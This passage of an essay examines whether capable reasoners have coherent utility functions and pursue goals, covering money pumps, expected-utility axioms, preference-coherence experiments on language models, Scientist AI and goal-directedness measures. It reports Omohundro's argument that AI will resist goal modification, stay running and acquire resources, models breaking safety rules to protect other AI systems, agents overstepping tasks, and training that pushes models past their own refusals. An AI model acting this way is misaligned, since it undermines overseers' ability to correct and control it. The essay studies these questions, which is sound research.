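It now holds the coffee it started with and is 3 dollars poorer, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a *money pump* and call an agent that would go along with it exploitable. Such an agent can also lose without a trader. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes someone with circular preferences about which city to be in, who wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

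An agent avoids this loss by ranking the drinks from best to worst, and any of the six ways to rank three drinks without ties works equally well. As Yudkowsky points out about pizza toppings, nobody can derive from this argument that pineapple tastes better than mushroom.

### Four axioms and a number

A ranking is enough when the agent knows the outcome of each choice. For choices with uncertain outcomes, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger result in the 1940s about *lotteries*, which give each of several outcomes with a known probability. The notation A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it prefers A or is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. In a common modern version, the theorem has four axioms, in which p and q are strictly between 0 and 1.

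1. *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. This rules out the circle of drinks.
3. *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are p and q such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. The agent will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the risk of C is small enough, but not if it is too large.
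4. *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every p and C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a half chance of tea to a half chance of coffee, if the other half is the same in both cases.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when some function U, its *utility function*, gives every outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + ..., where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. The zero point and unit of U are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

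For example, an agent might prefer a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. On a scale where the car has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, the bicycle's utility is 0.3 if the agent is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and a 30 per cent chance of the car. A 50 per cent chance of the bicycle is then worth 0.15, so the agent will prefer a 20 per cent chance of the car, which is worth 0.2. An observer who has found one point of indifference can predict choices the agent has not yet faced.

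Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world. Such a system, he argued, will want to avoid self-inflicted losses, so it will turn its goals into a utility function and maximise it. It will then protect that function from modification, because a modified version would pursue something else. It will also try to stay in operation and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. On this argument, an observer could predict these drives without knowing the system's particular goal. But Omohundro included goals in his definition of an AI, so his argument can't show that a good reasoner will have any.

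### Do the theorems show that inconsistency costs anything?

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the first step. Writers on AI safety often refer to "coherence theorems", which are said to show that an agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that the agent itself ranks below another it could have followed. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent that satisfies their axioms has a utility function, but not that an agent loses anything by breaking one. Showing that requires a separate argument for each axiom.

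Completeness is the hardest case. Suppose an agent owns a violin and 10 dollars. It has no preference between the violin and a canoe, and adding 10 dollars to the violin doesn't create one. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the violin with the 10 dollars to the canoe. The agent could then trade the violin and the 10 dollars for the canoe, and the canoe for the violin alone. It would have lost 10 dollars without ever accepting something it liked less than what it held.

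Thornley answers that an agent doesn't need complete preferences to avoid this loss. It can instead follow a rule of never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the violin with 10 dollars, it would refuse the violin without the money. This agent would be harder to predict than a maximiser, because whether it will swap a canoe for a violin depends on what it turned down earlier as well as on what it likes.

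In the discussion under *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader called the title plainly wrong and wanted a more compelling case against completeness. Other defenders use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result of the form "an agent that doesn't hurt itself in this way can be described as consistent in that way". They are right that such results exist. Statisticians' *complete class theorem*, for instance, connects avoiding dominated strategies with acting on a consistent set of probabilities. But it starts from a numerical scale of losses, so it assumes that the agent's preferences about outcomes are already ordered. Thornley is right that the mathematics doesn't force an agent to have complete preferences.

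### Is it worth being consistent?

Even a real weakness may not be worth removing. Adam Bales discusses this in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which examines the whole argument that we can predict an AI system's behaviour because it will avoid exploitation. Bales rejects all three of the argument's premises, which in Harris's summary are that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximiser of expected utility will do.

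Against the second, he points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, however small. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

He argues against the first by weighing the benefit of consistency against the effort it takes. A money pump does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. In practice, people usually exploit one another by other means, such as fraud or better information, and a perfectly consistent agent is vulnerable to those too. Checking every choice against every other also takes a great deal of computation. Developers who want a more capable system may do better to put that effort into teaching it about a subject such as financial markets.

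Companies show that competition doesn't always remove circular preferences. Bales imagines a board on which Alice, Bob and Carol decide by majority vote. Their preferences could be as follows.

- Alice ranks Z first, then X, then Y.
- Bob ranks X first, then Y, then Z.
- Carol ranks Y first, then Z, then X.

Suppose a board's three directors vote on options X, Y and Z, two at a time. Alice and Bob outvote Carol for X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice for Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob for Z over X. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board's run in a circle, though it can still make decisions by voting. In Minsky's terms, the board is an incoherent agency made up of coherent agents. An AI system made of several models that vote on a decision could have the same problem, however well each model reasons.

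Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales cites observations that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while humans break them. This may be because humans notice more differences between situations and care about more of them, so they have more preferences to reconcile.

Bales still thinks exploitation can matter. He expects pressure towards consistency to be strongest in situations that a system meets often and in which others could exploit it. This is reasonable but much weaker than the original argument, because a system with consistent preferences about prices could have inconsistent ones about matters on which nobody trades with it.

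### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The remaining claim is that maximisers are predictable. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, argued that knowing only that a system maximises expected utility tells an observer nothing about its behaviour. Take any system and write down what it would do after every possible history. Then define a utility function by

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

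Whatever a system does, its behaviour perfectly maximises some utility function. Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. It maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch on schedule, though nobody would say the robot was trying to achieve anything.

The same method can make the agent with the drinks consistent. If its outcomes include the time, it may value tea most at the first trade, juice most at the second and coffee most at the third, and value each change at more than a dollar. On this description, its preferences are not circular and it got what it paid for. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence.

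Shah's critics mostly accept the logic too. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that pressure to be coherent moves systems towards pursuing goals even if logic doesn't require them to. Another reply supplements the theorem with an argument about training. If developers reward a model for results, such as passing tests or profitable trades, strategies that keep returning to where they started earn less reward, so training makes them rarer. This is plausible, but it depends on how developers train their models and applies only to what the training rewards.

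So a utility function helps an observer predict an agent's choices only if the observer knows what it contains. In the example of the car and the bicycle, the observer had to know the number 0.3 and assume that the agent cared about owning vehicles and not, for instance, about the order in which it received them. An observer who knew only that some such number existed could not have predicted whether the agent would choose the bicycle or a half chance of the car.

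### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can avoid Shah's trivial utility functions by fixing the list of outcomes in advance. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes such as "You receive $1,000 to use however you want", taken from a list of 510 in 30 categories. They then looked for a single scale of utilities that would reproduce the choices.

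Models do not always give the same answer, so the scale has to allow for variation. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in Φ(1), or about 84 per cent, of trials.

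A model could easily fail this test, because the 510 outcomes form about 130,000 pairs and no single scale can fit them well if many of the choices are circular. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became larger and more capable, the scale fitted their choices better and circular preferences became rarer. They concluded that language models develop increasingly coherent values, which nobody deliberately gave them. This is the best direct evidence that greater capability makes preferences more coherent.

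One objection is that the answers may depend on how the researcher asks. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys that are supposed to show which culture's values a language model shares: that the model's apparent values stay the same when the survey design changes, that its values on some issues predict its values on others, and that prompts can reliably make it represent a given culture. It found little support for any of them. In particular, changes in the format of a question, which should make no difference, changed the preferences the models expressed.

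The two findings are compatible, because a model may answer 100,000 questions consistently in one format and give a different, equally consistent set of answers in another. But an observer can use those preferences to predict what the model will do in its work only if they stay the same when it moves from a questionnaire to a task. The cultural surveys cover different questions from those in *Utility Engineering*, so they don't show how much its results would shift.

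### One hundred ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested in *Incoherent Values?* whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. For example, someone who would rather have a mediocre generator than a concert ticket should also rather have an excellent generator than the ticket. This matters for prediction because an observer usually has to infer new choices from slightly different ones already seen.

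They took statements from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a "ladder" with seven rungs. After checks, they kept 100 ladders. They then asked each model to compare every rung with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials. This came to 7 × 30 × 20 = 4,200 questions per ladder and about 420,000 per model.

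Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per rung. A coherent model's curve should never fall as the rungs get better. The main measure, *strict monotonicity*, is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall. A second measure, based on the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, is the share with a statistically reliable upward trend, even if they sometimes dip. The scores for the six models tested both with and without reasoning are percentages.

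| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

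Reasoning raised strict monotonicity a lot in all three sizes of GPT-5.4 and a little in two other models, but lowered it in GLM-4.5. Larger models did not consistently score higher. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full model both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models on the output of larger ones may make them more coherent, though they did not test this.

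When comparing two rungs of the same ladder directly, the models nearly always chose the better one. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so in 99.0 per cent of trials. But in more than half of its curves, it chose at least one better rung less often than a worse one when each was compared with the same outside statement.

Such a dip does not always mean that a model's preferences are circular. A model that chooses one rung in 18 of 20 trials and the next in 17 fails the strict test, although it clearly prefers both rungs to the comparison statement. Nobody could use that dip to take money from it through a series of trades. Its preferences would be circular only if it preferred the worse rung to the statement, the statement to the better rung, and the better rung to the worse one. The strict score therefore overstates how often the models' preferences are circular.

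In another way, the measure is too lenient, because a flat curve never falls and so passes. The researchers reversed the order half the time, so a program that answered "A" to every question would choose each rung in half of its trials. It would score 100 per cent for strict monotonicity while showing no upward trend. The trend score fell with reasoning in all six models. Claude Opus 4.6, which came top on strict monotonicity, had the flattest curves and the lowest trend score. A flat curve can be sensible if the comparison statement is much better or much worse than every rung. Still, part of the apparent gain from reasoning may arise because the models' choices depend less on the rung.

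A third test suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers fitted a formula to 80 per cent of the pairs and used it to predict choices in the rest. The score was how often the formula gave a higher probability to a trial in which the model chose the rung than to one in which it did not, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The average score was 91.8 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent when they shuffled the rung numbers. With reasoning on, the score rose in all six models, for example from 85.4 to 94.3 per cent in GPT-5.4 Nano. On these questions, the models' choices became somewhat easier to predict when they reasoned, although the score's margin over the shuffled version grew in four models and shrank in two.

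The ladders are another weak point, because AI models wrote and judged them. Human reviewers picked out 35 for revision, but GPT-5.5 did the final checks on 146 ladders. In one check, it judged whether each step up a ladder changed only the intended property. Only 9 ladders clearly passed, 22 clearly failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones because they wanted strong evidence against a ladder before dropping it. Some of the dips may therefore be reasonable reactions to unintended changes in the wording. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that some neighbouring rungs may be too similar for a model to tell apart.

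The researchers also limited the GPT-5.4 models to 150 or 200 tokens of output, about a paragraph, so the experiment can't show what long deliberation would do.

Coherence varied with the subject. With reasoning on, the average score for strict monotonicity was 89 per cent on statements about life and species but 39 per cent on personal freedom. In GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the score on life and species from 56 to 90 per cent, but the score on religion only from 7 to 10 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning brings out an order already present in a model rather than creating one. They suggest that the training text contains real disagreement about religion and freedom, which the models reproduce. They may be right, but there was only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom, so the wording of a few statements could explain the difference.

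*Incoherent Values?* is evidence against the idea that larger models automatically have more coherent preferences, and limited evidence that reasoning helps. It does not refute *Utility Engineering*, because a model can have few circular preferences on a fixed list of items and still respond unevenly when the items change.

### Reasoning models in economic games

In an economic game, researchers can compare a model's choice with the choice that game theory predicts for a player who cares only about their own points. In the *public goods game*, for example, four players have 100 points each and decide whether to keep them or put them in a common pool. The pool doubles, and all four players share it equally. Each contribution of 100 becomes 200 and returns 50 to every player, so contributing leaves a player with 50 fewer points than keeping the 100, whatever the others do. Game theory therefore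 predicts that nobody contributes, even though everyone would end up with 200 points if all four contributed and only 100 if nobody did.

Li and Shirado tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, contributed in 96 per cent of cases, compared with only 20 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. GPT-4o became less cooperative when they prompted it to reason step by step or reflect on its answer. Reasoning models from several developers also cooperated less in other games and were less willing to pay to punish players who behaved unfairly. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

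In this experiment, reasoning did move choices towards the textbook prediction. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the effect is not universal. Zheng and colleagues found that some reasoning models had trouble adapting their strategy in simple games. The title of Li and Shirado's paper refers to a similar pattern in people, who in some experiments give more when they decide quickly than when they have time to calculate.

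The result is little evidence about preference coherence, because players who contribute and players who don't can both be consistent. Suppose a player values each point that another player receives at w times a point of its own. By contributing, it loses 50 points and gives 50 to each of three others, so it gains 150w − 50 in utility. If w is above one third, it will contribute every time, and its preferences satisfy all four axioms. An observer who knows that a model reasons well and never contradicts itself would still need to know w to predict its choice. In Li and Shirado's experiments, the choices changed when the models reasoned, as if w had dropped. An observer who had estimated w from GPT-4o's quick answers would therefore have predicted the wrong choice when it reasoned.

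## Does ability lead to the pursuit of a goal?

A program can reason superbly and never contradict itself, yet do nothing until someone types a question. The fourth of the five claims is that a system that can achieve a goal will use its abilities to do so. This may mean that skill in reasoning gives a system aims of its own, or only that a system will use its full ability to pursue an aim that someone gives it.

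### A prover with nothing to prove

Minsky pointed out that a logical system without a goal would endlessly produce pointless truths. A program that works through all possible proofs from the axioms of arithmetic, in order of length, will eventually prove that there are infinitely many primes, but nothing in the rules marks this theorem as better than the equally valid ones listed near it. To make the program look for useful truths, a programmer has to add a measure of usefulness, such as how much a theorem shortens later proofs, or give the program a particular theorem to prove.

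A theorem prover with a target has a goal in a thin sense, since it searches until it finds a proof. But the target comes with the request, and the prover does not look for another afterwards.

A system can also be skilled at planning without having an aim. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that language models wrote plans of several hundred steps that a checking program verified as valid. In such tests, each task states the goal that the plan must achieve.

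### Can reason set ends?

The philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Travellers may work out that a bridge is closed, but this changes their route only if they want to cross the river. Hume allowed that reason can correct a desire that rests on a false belief. It can also lead from one aim to another, as when a mathematician who wants to prove a theorem comes to want to prove a lemma. But the person must already want something. Hume even wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

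Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. If he is right, we cannot work out a system's final goal from its level of intelligence. The thesis concerns what is possible, so we can't infer from it which combinations developers are likely to produce, or whether a capable system will have a final goal at all.

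Rationalist philosophers reply that reason can judge ends as well as means. Immanuel Kant argued that someone who borrows money on a promise they don't mean to keep could not rationally will that everyone did the same, because nobody would then believe such promises. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences seem irrational, even though he need not have false beliefs about what agony is like and his preferences could satisfy all four axioms of expected utility.

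If the rationalists are right, excellent reasoners might converge on the same ends, which would make them easier to predict. But a system would also have to act on its conclusions about what it ought to do. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise accepted an argument's premises without drawing the conclusion, and a program could similarly prove McCarthy's sentence SHOULD(WALK(I,CAR)) without moving, if nobody has connected such sentences to its motors. Bostrom's thesis is also compatible with Parfit's verdict that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, since by "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could be very skilled at these and still share the man's indifference.

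I don't see how the example of the theorem prover could settle this dispute about reason in general, but it does settle the narrower point here.

 Formal reasoning can exist without any ends of its own.

### A predictor without preferences

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a much more powerful system on the same principle, that understanding, however deep, can be separated from any preference about how the world unfolds. He conceived the design, called *Scientist AI*, and the nonprofit LawZero is developing it.

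Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act in the world. They treat a goal as an arbitrary choice to prefer one outcome over another when the evidence does not require it. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that estimates as accurately as it can whether a scan shows a tumour has no goal, but it gains one if its developers give tumours double weight.

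Scientist AI would answer questions with probabilities. One part would propose causal explanations of the data, and another would average their predictions, giving more weight to the more probable explanations. For a well-posed question, the data and the starting assumptions determine one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for the effects it would have. A question with an impossible premise has no single correct answer, because the probability of Y given X is P(X and Y)/P(X), which becomes 0/0 if X is impossible. Training could not rule out any answer to such a question, so the system could choose one for its effects. Bengio and colleagues compare this with explosion in logic, and want the system to avoid these questions.

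The training is also meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that training use a fixed set of data and never reward a prediction for what happens after people use it. The data would also distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain human aims instead of imitating them. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation may be why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, although this did not serve the user's goal. If so, a model can acquire something like a drive from its training text, whether or not it is good at mathematics.

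The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the data equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The bound is useful only if both numbers are small, which the paper argues for but does not measure. It also covers only harms that need large or coordinated errors. The paper sets out requirements for relabelling the data but does not give a finished method. Scientist AI is therefore an argument that great intelligence without goals is possible, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

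### Putting the predictor in a loop

A predictor without goals can become part of an agent with very little extra code. The code only has to repeat three steps:

1. Ask the predictor which action is most likely to lead to the goal.
2. Carry out that action.
3. Add the result to the next question.

The predictor still only estimates probabilities, but the whole system pursues a goal. Cordell Green's planner shows that a theorem prover can also be part of such a system, if a robot carries out the plan that the program extracts from the proof.

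Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025. Their answer is to keep the goal in the surrounding code, where people can inspect it, and to have the predictor check proposed actions for harm. In an example from *AI Safety*, the code might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would then forecast the consequences. Keeping the goal in the code makes it easier to find than if it were hidden among billions of learned numbers, but someone could still write a harmful goal into the code or leave out the check.

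The separation also depends on how developers train the system afterwards. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training the predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure to pursue goals. Developers would be tempted to do this because a system that learns from its results will probably do better work.

Even a predictor that only publishes forecasts can affect the world. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the bank fail. If it forecasts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money in, and the bank may survive as a result. Either forecast could therefore prove accurate, so the predictor cannot use accuracy to choose between them. One proposed solution is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, and another is to choose between the forecasts using an explicit rule in the surrounding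 code.

### Measuring effort against ability

Most language models, unlike Scientist AI, get their goals from a user's request. To find out how fully they pursue such goals, researchers have to separate lack of effort from lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of ability − random return).

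The *return* is the score on the task, such as the height of a tower in centimetres. Suppose random choices produce towers of 15 cm on average, an agent could reach 18 cm if it fully used its abilities, and it actually reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.67. The ratio compares the agent only with what it could do itself, so it would be the same even if a better builder could reach 19 cm with the same blocks. A ratio of 0 means the agent did no better than chance, and a ratio above 1 means the researchers underestimated its ability.

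The return at full use of ability is difficult to measure. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by splitting each task into parts and testing the parts separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. A single measurement of a 10 cm block was typically off by about 1 cm, while the average of 16 would typically be off by 0.25 cm.

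The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the larger task 10,000 times, each time adding recorded errors to the blocks' true heights and building a tower from the two that seemed tallest. The average true height of these towers showed what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it had when measuring was its only task.

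In a second task, the models knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, they had to build the towers while the environment sometimes replaced their action with a random one or showed them an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last task combined measuring, planning and building. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with 3, 4 and 5 blocks, using 30 random starting set-ups for each task and subtask.

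Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none. Longer text did not explain the decline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their small shortfalls might have been due to chance.

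More able models were not consistently more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement, but no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement. The models' ranking was fairly similar across the four tasks, which suggests that the ratio measures something more general than skill at one puzzle.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of its estimated ability.

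A low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks goals, because the study measures only how well it pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers may have trained it to keep answers short or finish quickly, which could conflict with measuring a block sixteen times. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but left them out because the models often invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. The results refute the general claim that a system will fully use its abilities, but they give little idea of how today's agents would score.

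### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b. They gave it a complete map of a grid with walls, and it had to move one square at a time to a goal. On 7-by-7 grids, an average of 97 per cent of its moves were the best available, but on 15-by-15 grids only 79 per cent were. Rotating or reflecting the map made no detectable difference.

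When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys usually matter in games. An observer who knew only the stated goal would not have predicted those detours.

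The researchers also tested whether the model made wrong moves because it had misread the map. They trained a small separate network to work out what each square contained from the model's internal activity. The resulting maps were blurred but usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded one. In those cases, the model may have been moving sensibly towards a goal whose position it had wrong.

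This explanation is plausible, but some of the matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves. The decoded map may also differ from what the model uses to choose its moves. When the researchers altered activity in a single layer, the moves did not reliably change. They got an effect only by altering every layer at once.

### Where a coding model's goal comes from

In a later study, *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals inside Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model for writing software. They gave it lists of two to four small programming jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found that they could tell which job the model would do next from the output of 122 *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. They identified the job correctly more than 90 per cent of the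 time from the heads' output at the indentation that starts a line, before the model had written any code for that job. When they took the signal from the model working on a Python program and inserted it while the model worked on a C++ program, the model usually did the same job in C++.

The model seems to reread this goal from the instructions rather than store it. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it repeatedly compares the instructions with what it has written so far and works on what remains. When they changed what the heads read from the instructions halfway through a job, the model switched to a different job. Much like the predictor in a loop, a system like this can pursue a goal for as long as the text indicates it.

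Such a goal may be less stable over a long task, when a lot of other text has accumulated. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) mentions a stock-trading simulation in which every agent tested drifted from its goal to some extent, especially when it had competing objectives. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that models of the size they studied do not reliably keep to a goal when they meet obstacles.

None of this work shows how goal-directed the strongest current models are. Nobody appears to have repeated Everitt and colleagues' measurement with the frontier models of 2026.

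### Training that rewards persistence

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents on long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The model reads files, changes code and runs tests over many steps, and receives a reward if the program works at the end. The reward reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including those in which the model recovered from an error.

Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks can strongly favour persistence. Suppose a task has 50 steps, with a 5 per cent chance of an obstacle at each. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle finishes with probability 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. An agent that overcomes four out of five obstacles has only a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step, so it finishes with probability 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. Most of the rewarded attempts will therefore show persistence, even if both agents are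 equally good at ordinary steps.

Recent agents may therefore pursue goals because their developers trained them to act, not because they are good at mathematics. The incidents of 2026 in which agents overstepped their tasks do not show which explanation is right, because frontier models are usually trained on both mathematics and long tasks.

Training on mathematics may also make a model more persistent. Ren and colleagues suspected that long solutions to mathematics problems had taught their models to push past obstacles, including the models' own refusals. If so, the length of the solutions may matter more than their subject.

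An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would train one copy of a base model on mathematics, a second on long tasks and a third on both, and leave a fourth unchanged. They would then measure how goal-directed each copy was on tasks unlike any used in training. A fifth copy, trained on mathematics problems with short solutions, would show whether the length of the solutions made the difference.

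They would need the ratio as well as the scores, because either kind of training could make a model more able. Suppose the original copy builds 17 cm towers when it could reach 18 cm, as in the earlier example. If training on mathematics raises these figures to 17.5 and 18.75 cm, the towers are taller but goal-directedness is still 0.67. If training on long tasks raises the actual height to 17.7 cm and the model could still reach only 18 cm, goal-directedness rises to 0.9.

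The tests should also include cases where the model should stop, for example because the user has allowed only three attempts. Everitt and colleagues noticed that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, which could be mistaken for determination if one only counts measurements. A model that continues past the user's limit has learned to keep going whether or not that serves the goal it was given.

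## How much behaviour varies from one run to the next

The last of the five claims is that an observer can predict what a strong reasoner will do. The simplest way is to watch it do a task once and expect the same thing next time. This works for a pocket calculator but less well for a language model, whose answers depend on chance, the exact wording of the request and even how many other people are using the same server.

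### Why the same request gets different answers

The randomness comes from sampling, and users can often reduce it by lowering a setting called *temperature*. At temperature T, the program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if a model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, then at a temperature of 0.5 the program squares these to get 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable word, so sampling adds no randomness.

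Lowering the temperature does not remove variation caused by differences in wording. Two customers who write "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" want the same thing, but the model calculates its probabilities from different text. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite each test task five times in the style of a hurried user. One formal question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became a message beginning "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" On open-ended research tasks, several models did noticeably worse with the rewrites, although most still did well when a tool timed out or returned an error. The rewrites lowered performance less in a simulated customer service job, where few actions are possible.

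Answers can vary even when the prompt is identical and the temperature is zero, because computers round their results. A machine that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers still affects the last ones.

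Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this affects users. A server processes many people's requests together in batches. Each processor core can do whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but this would leave some cores idle when the batch is small. The software may then split a sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. The answer one person gets can therefore depend on how many other people sent requests at the same time. Given exactly the same batch, the server computes the same numbers, so the variation does not come from parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which had been a popular explanation.

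Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, but once two answers differ by a word, the model is continuing from different text, so the answers can diverge further.

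Engineers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab made the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the software, and a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

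*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can also change a model's responses. The effect is worst in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought and sometimes a different answer. The long reasoning that helps a model with mathematics therefore also gives small differences more steps over which to grow.

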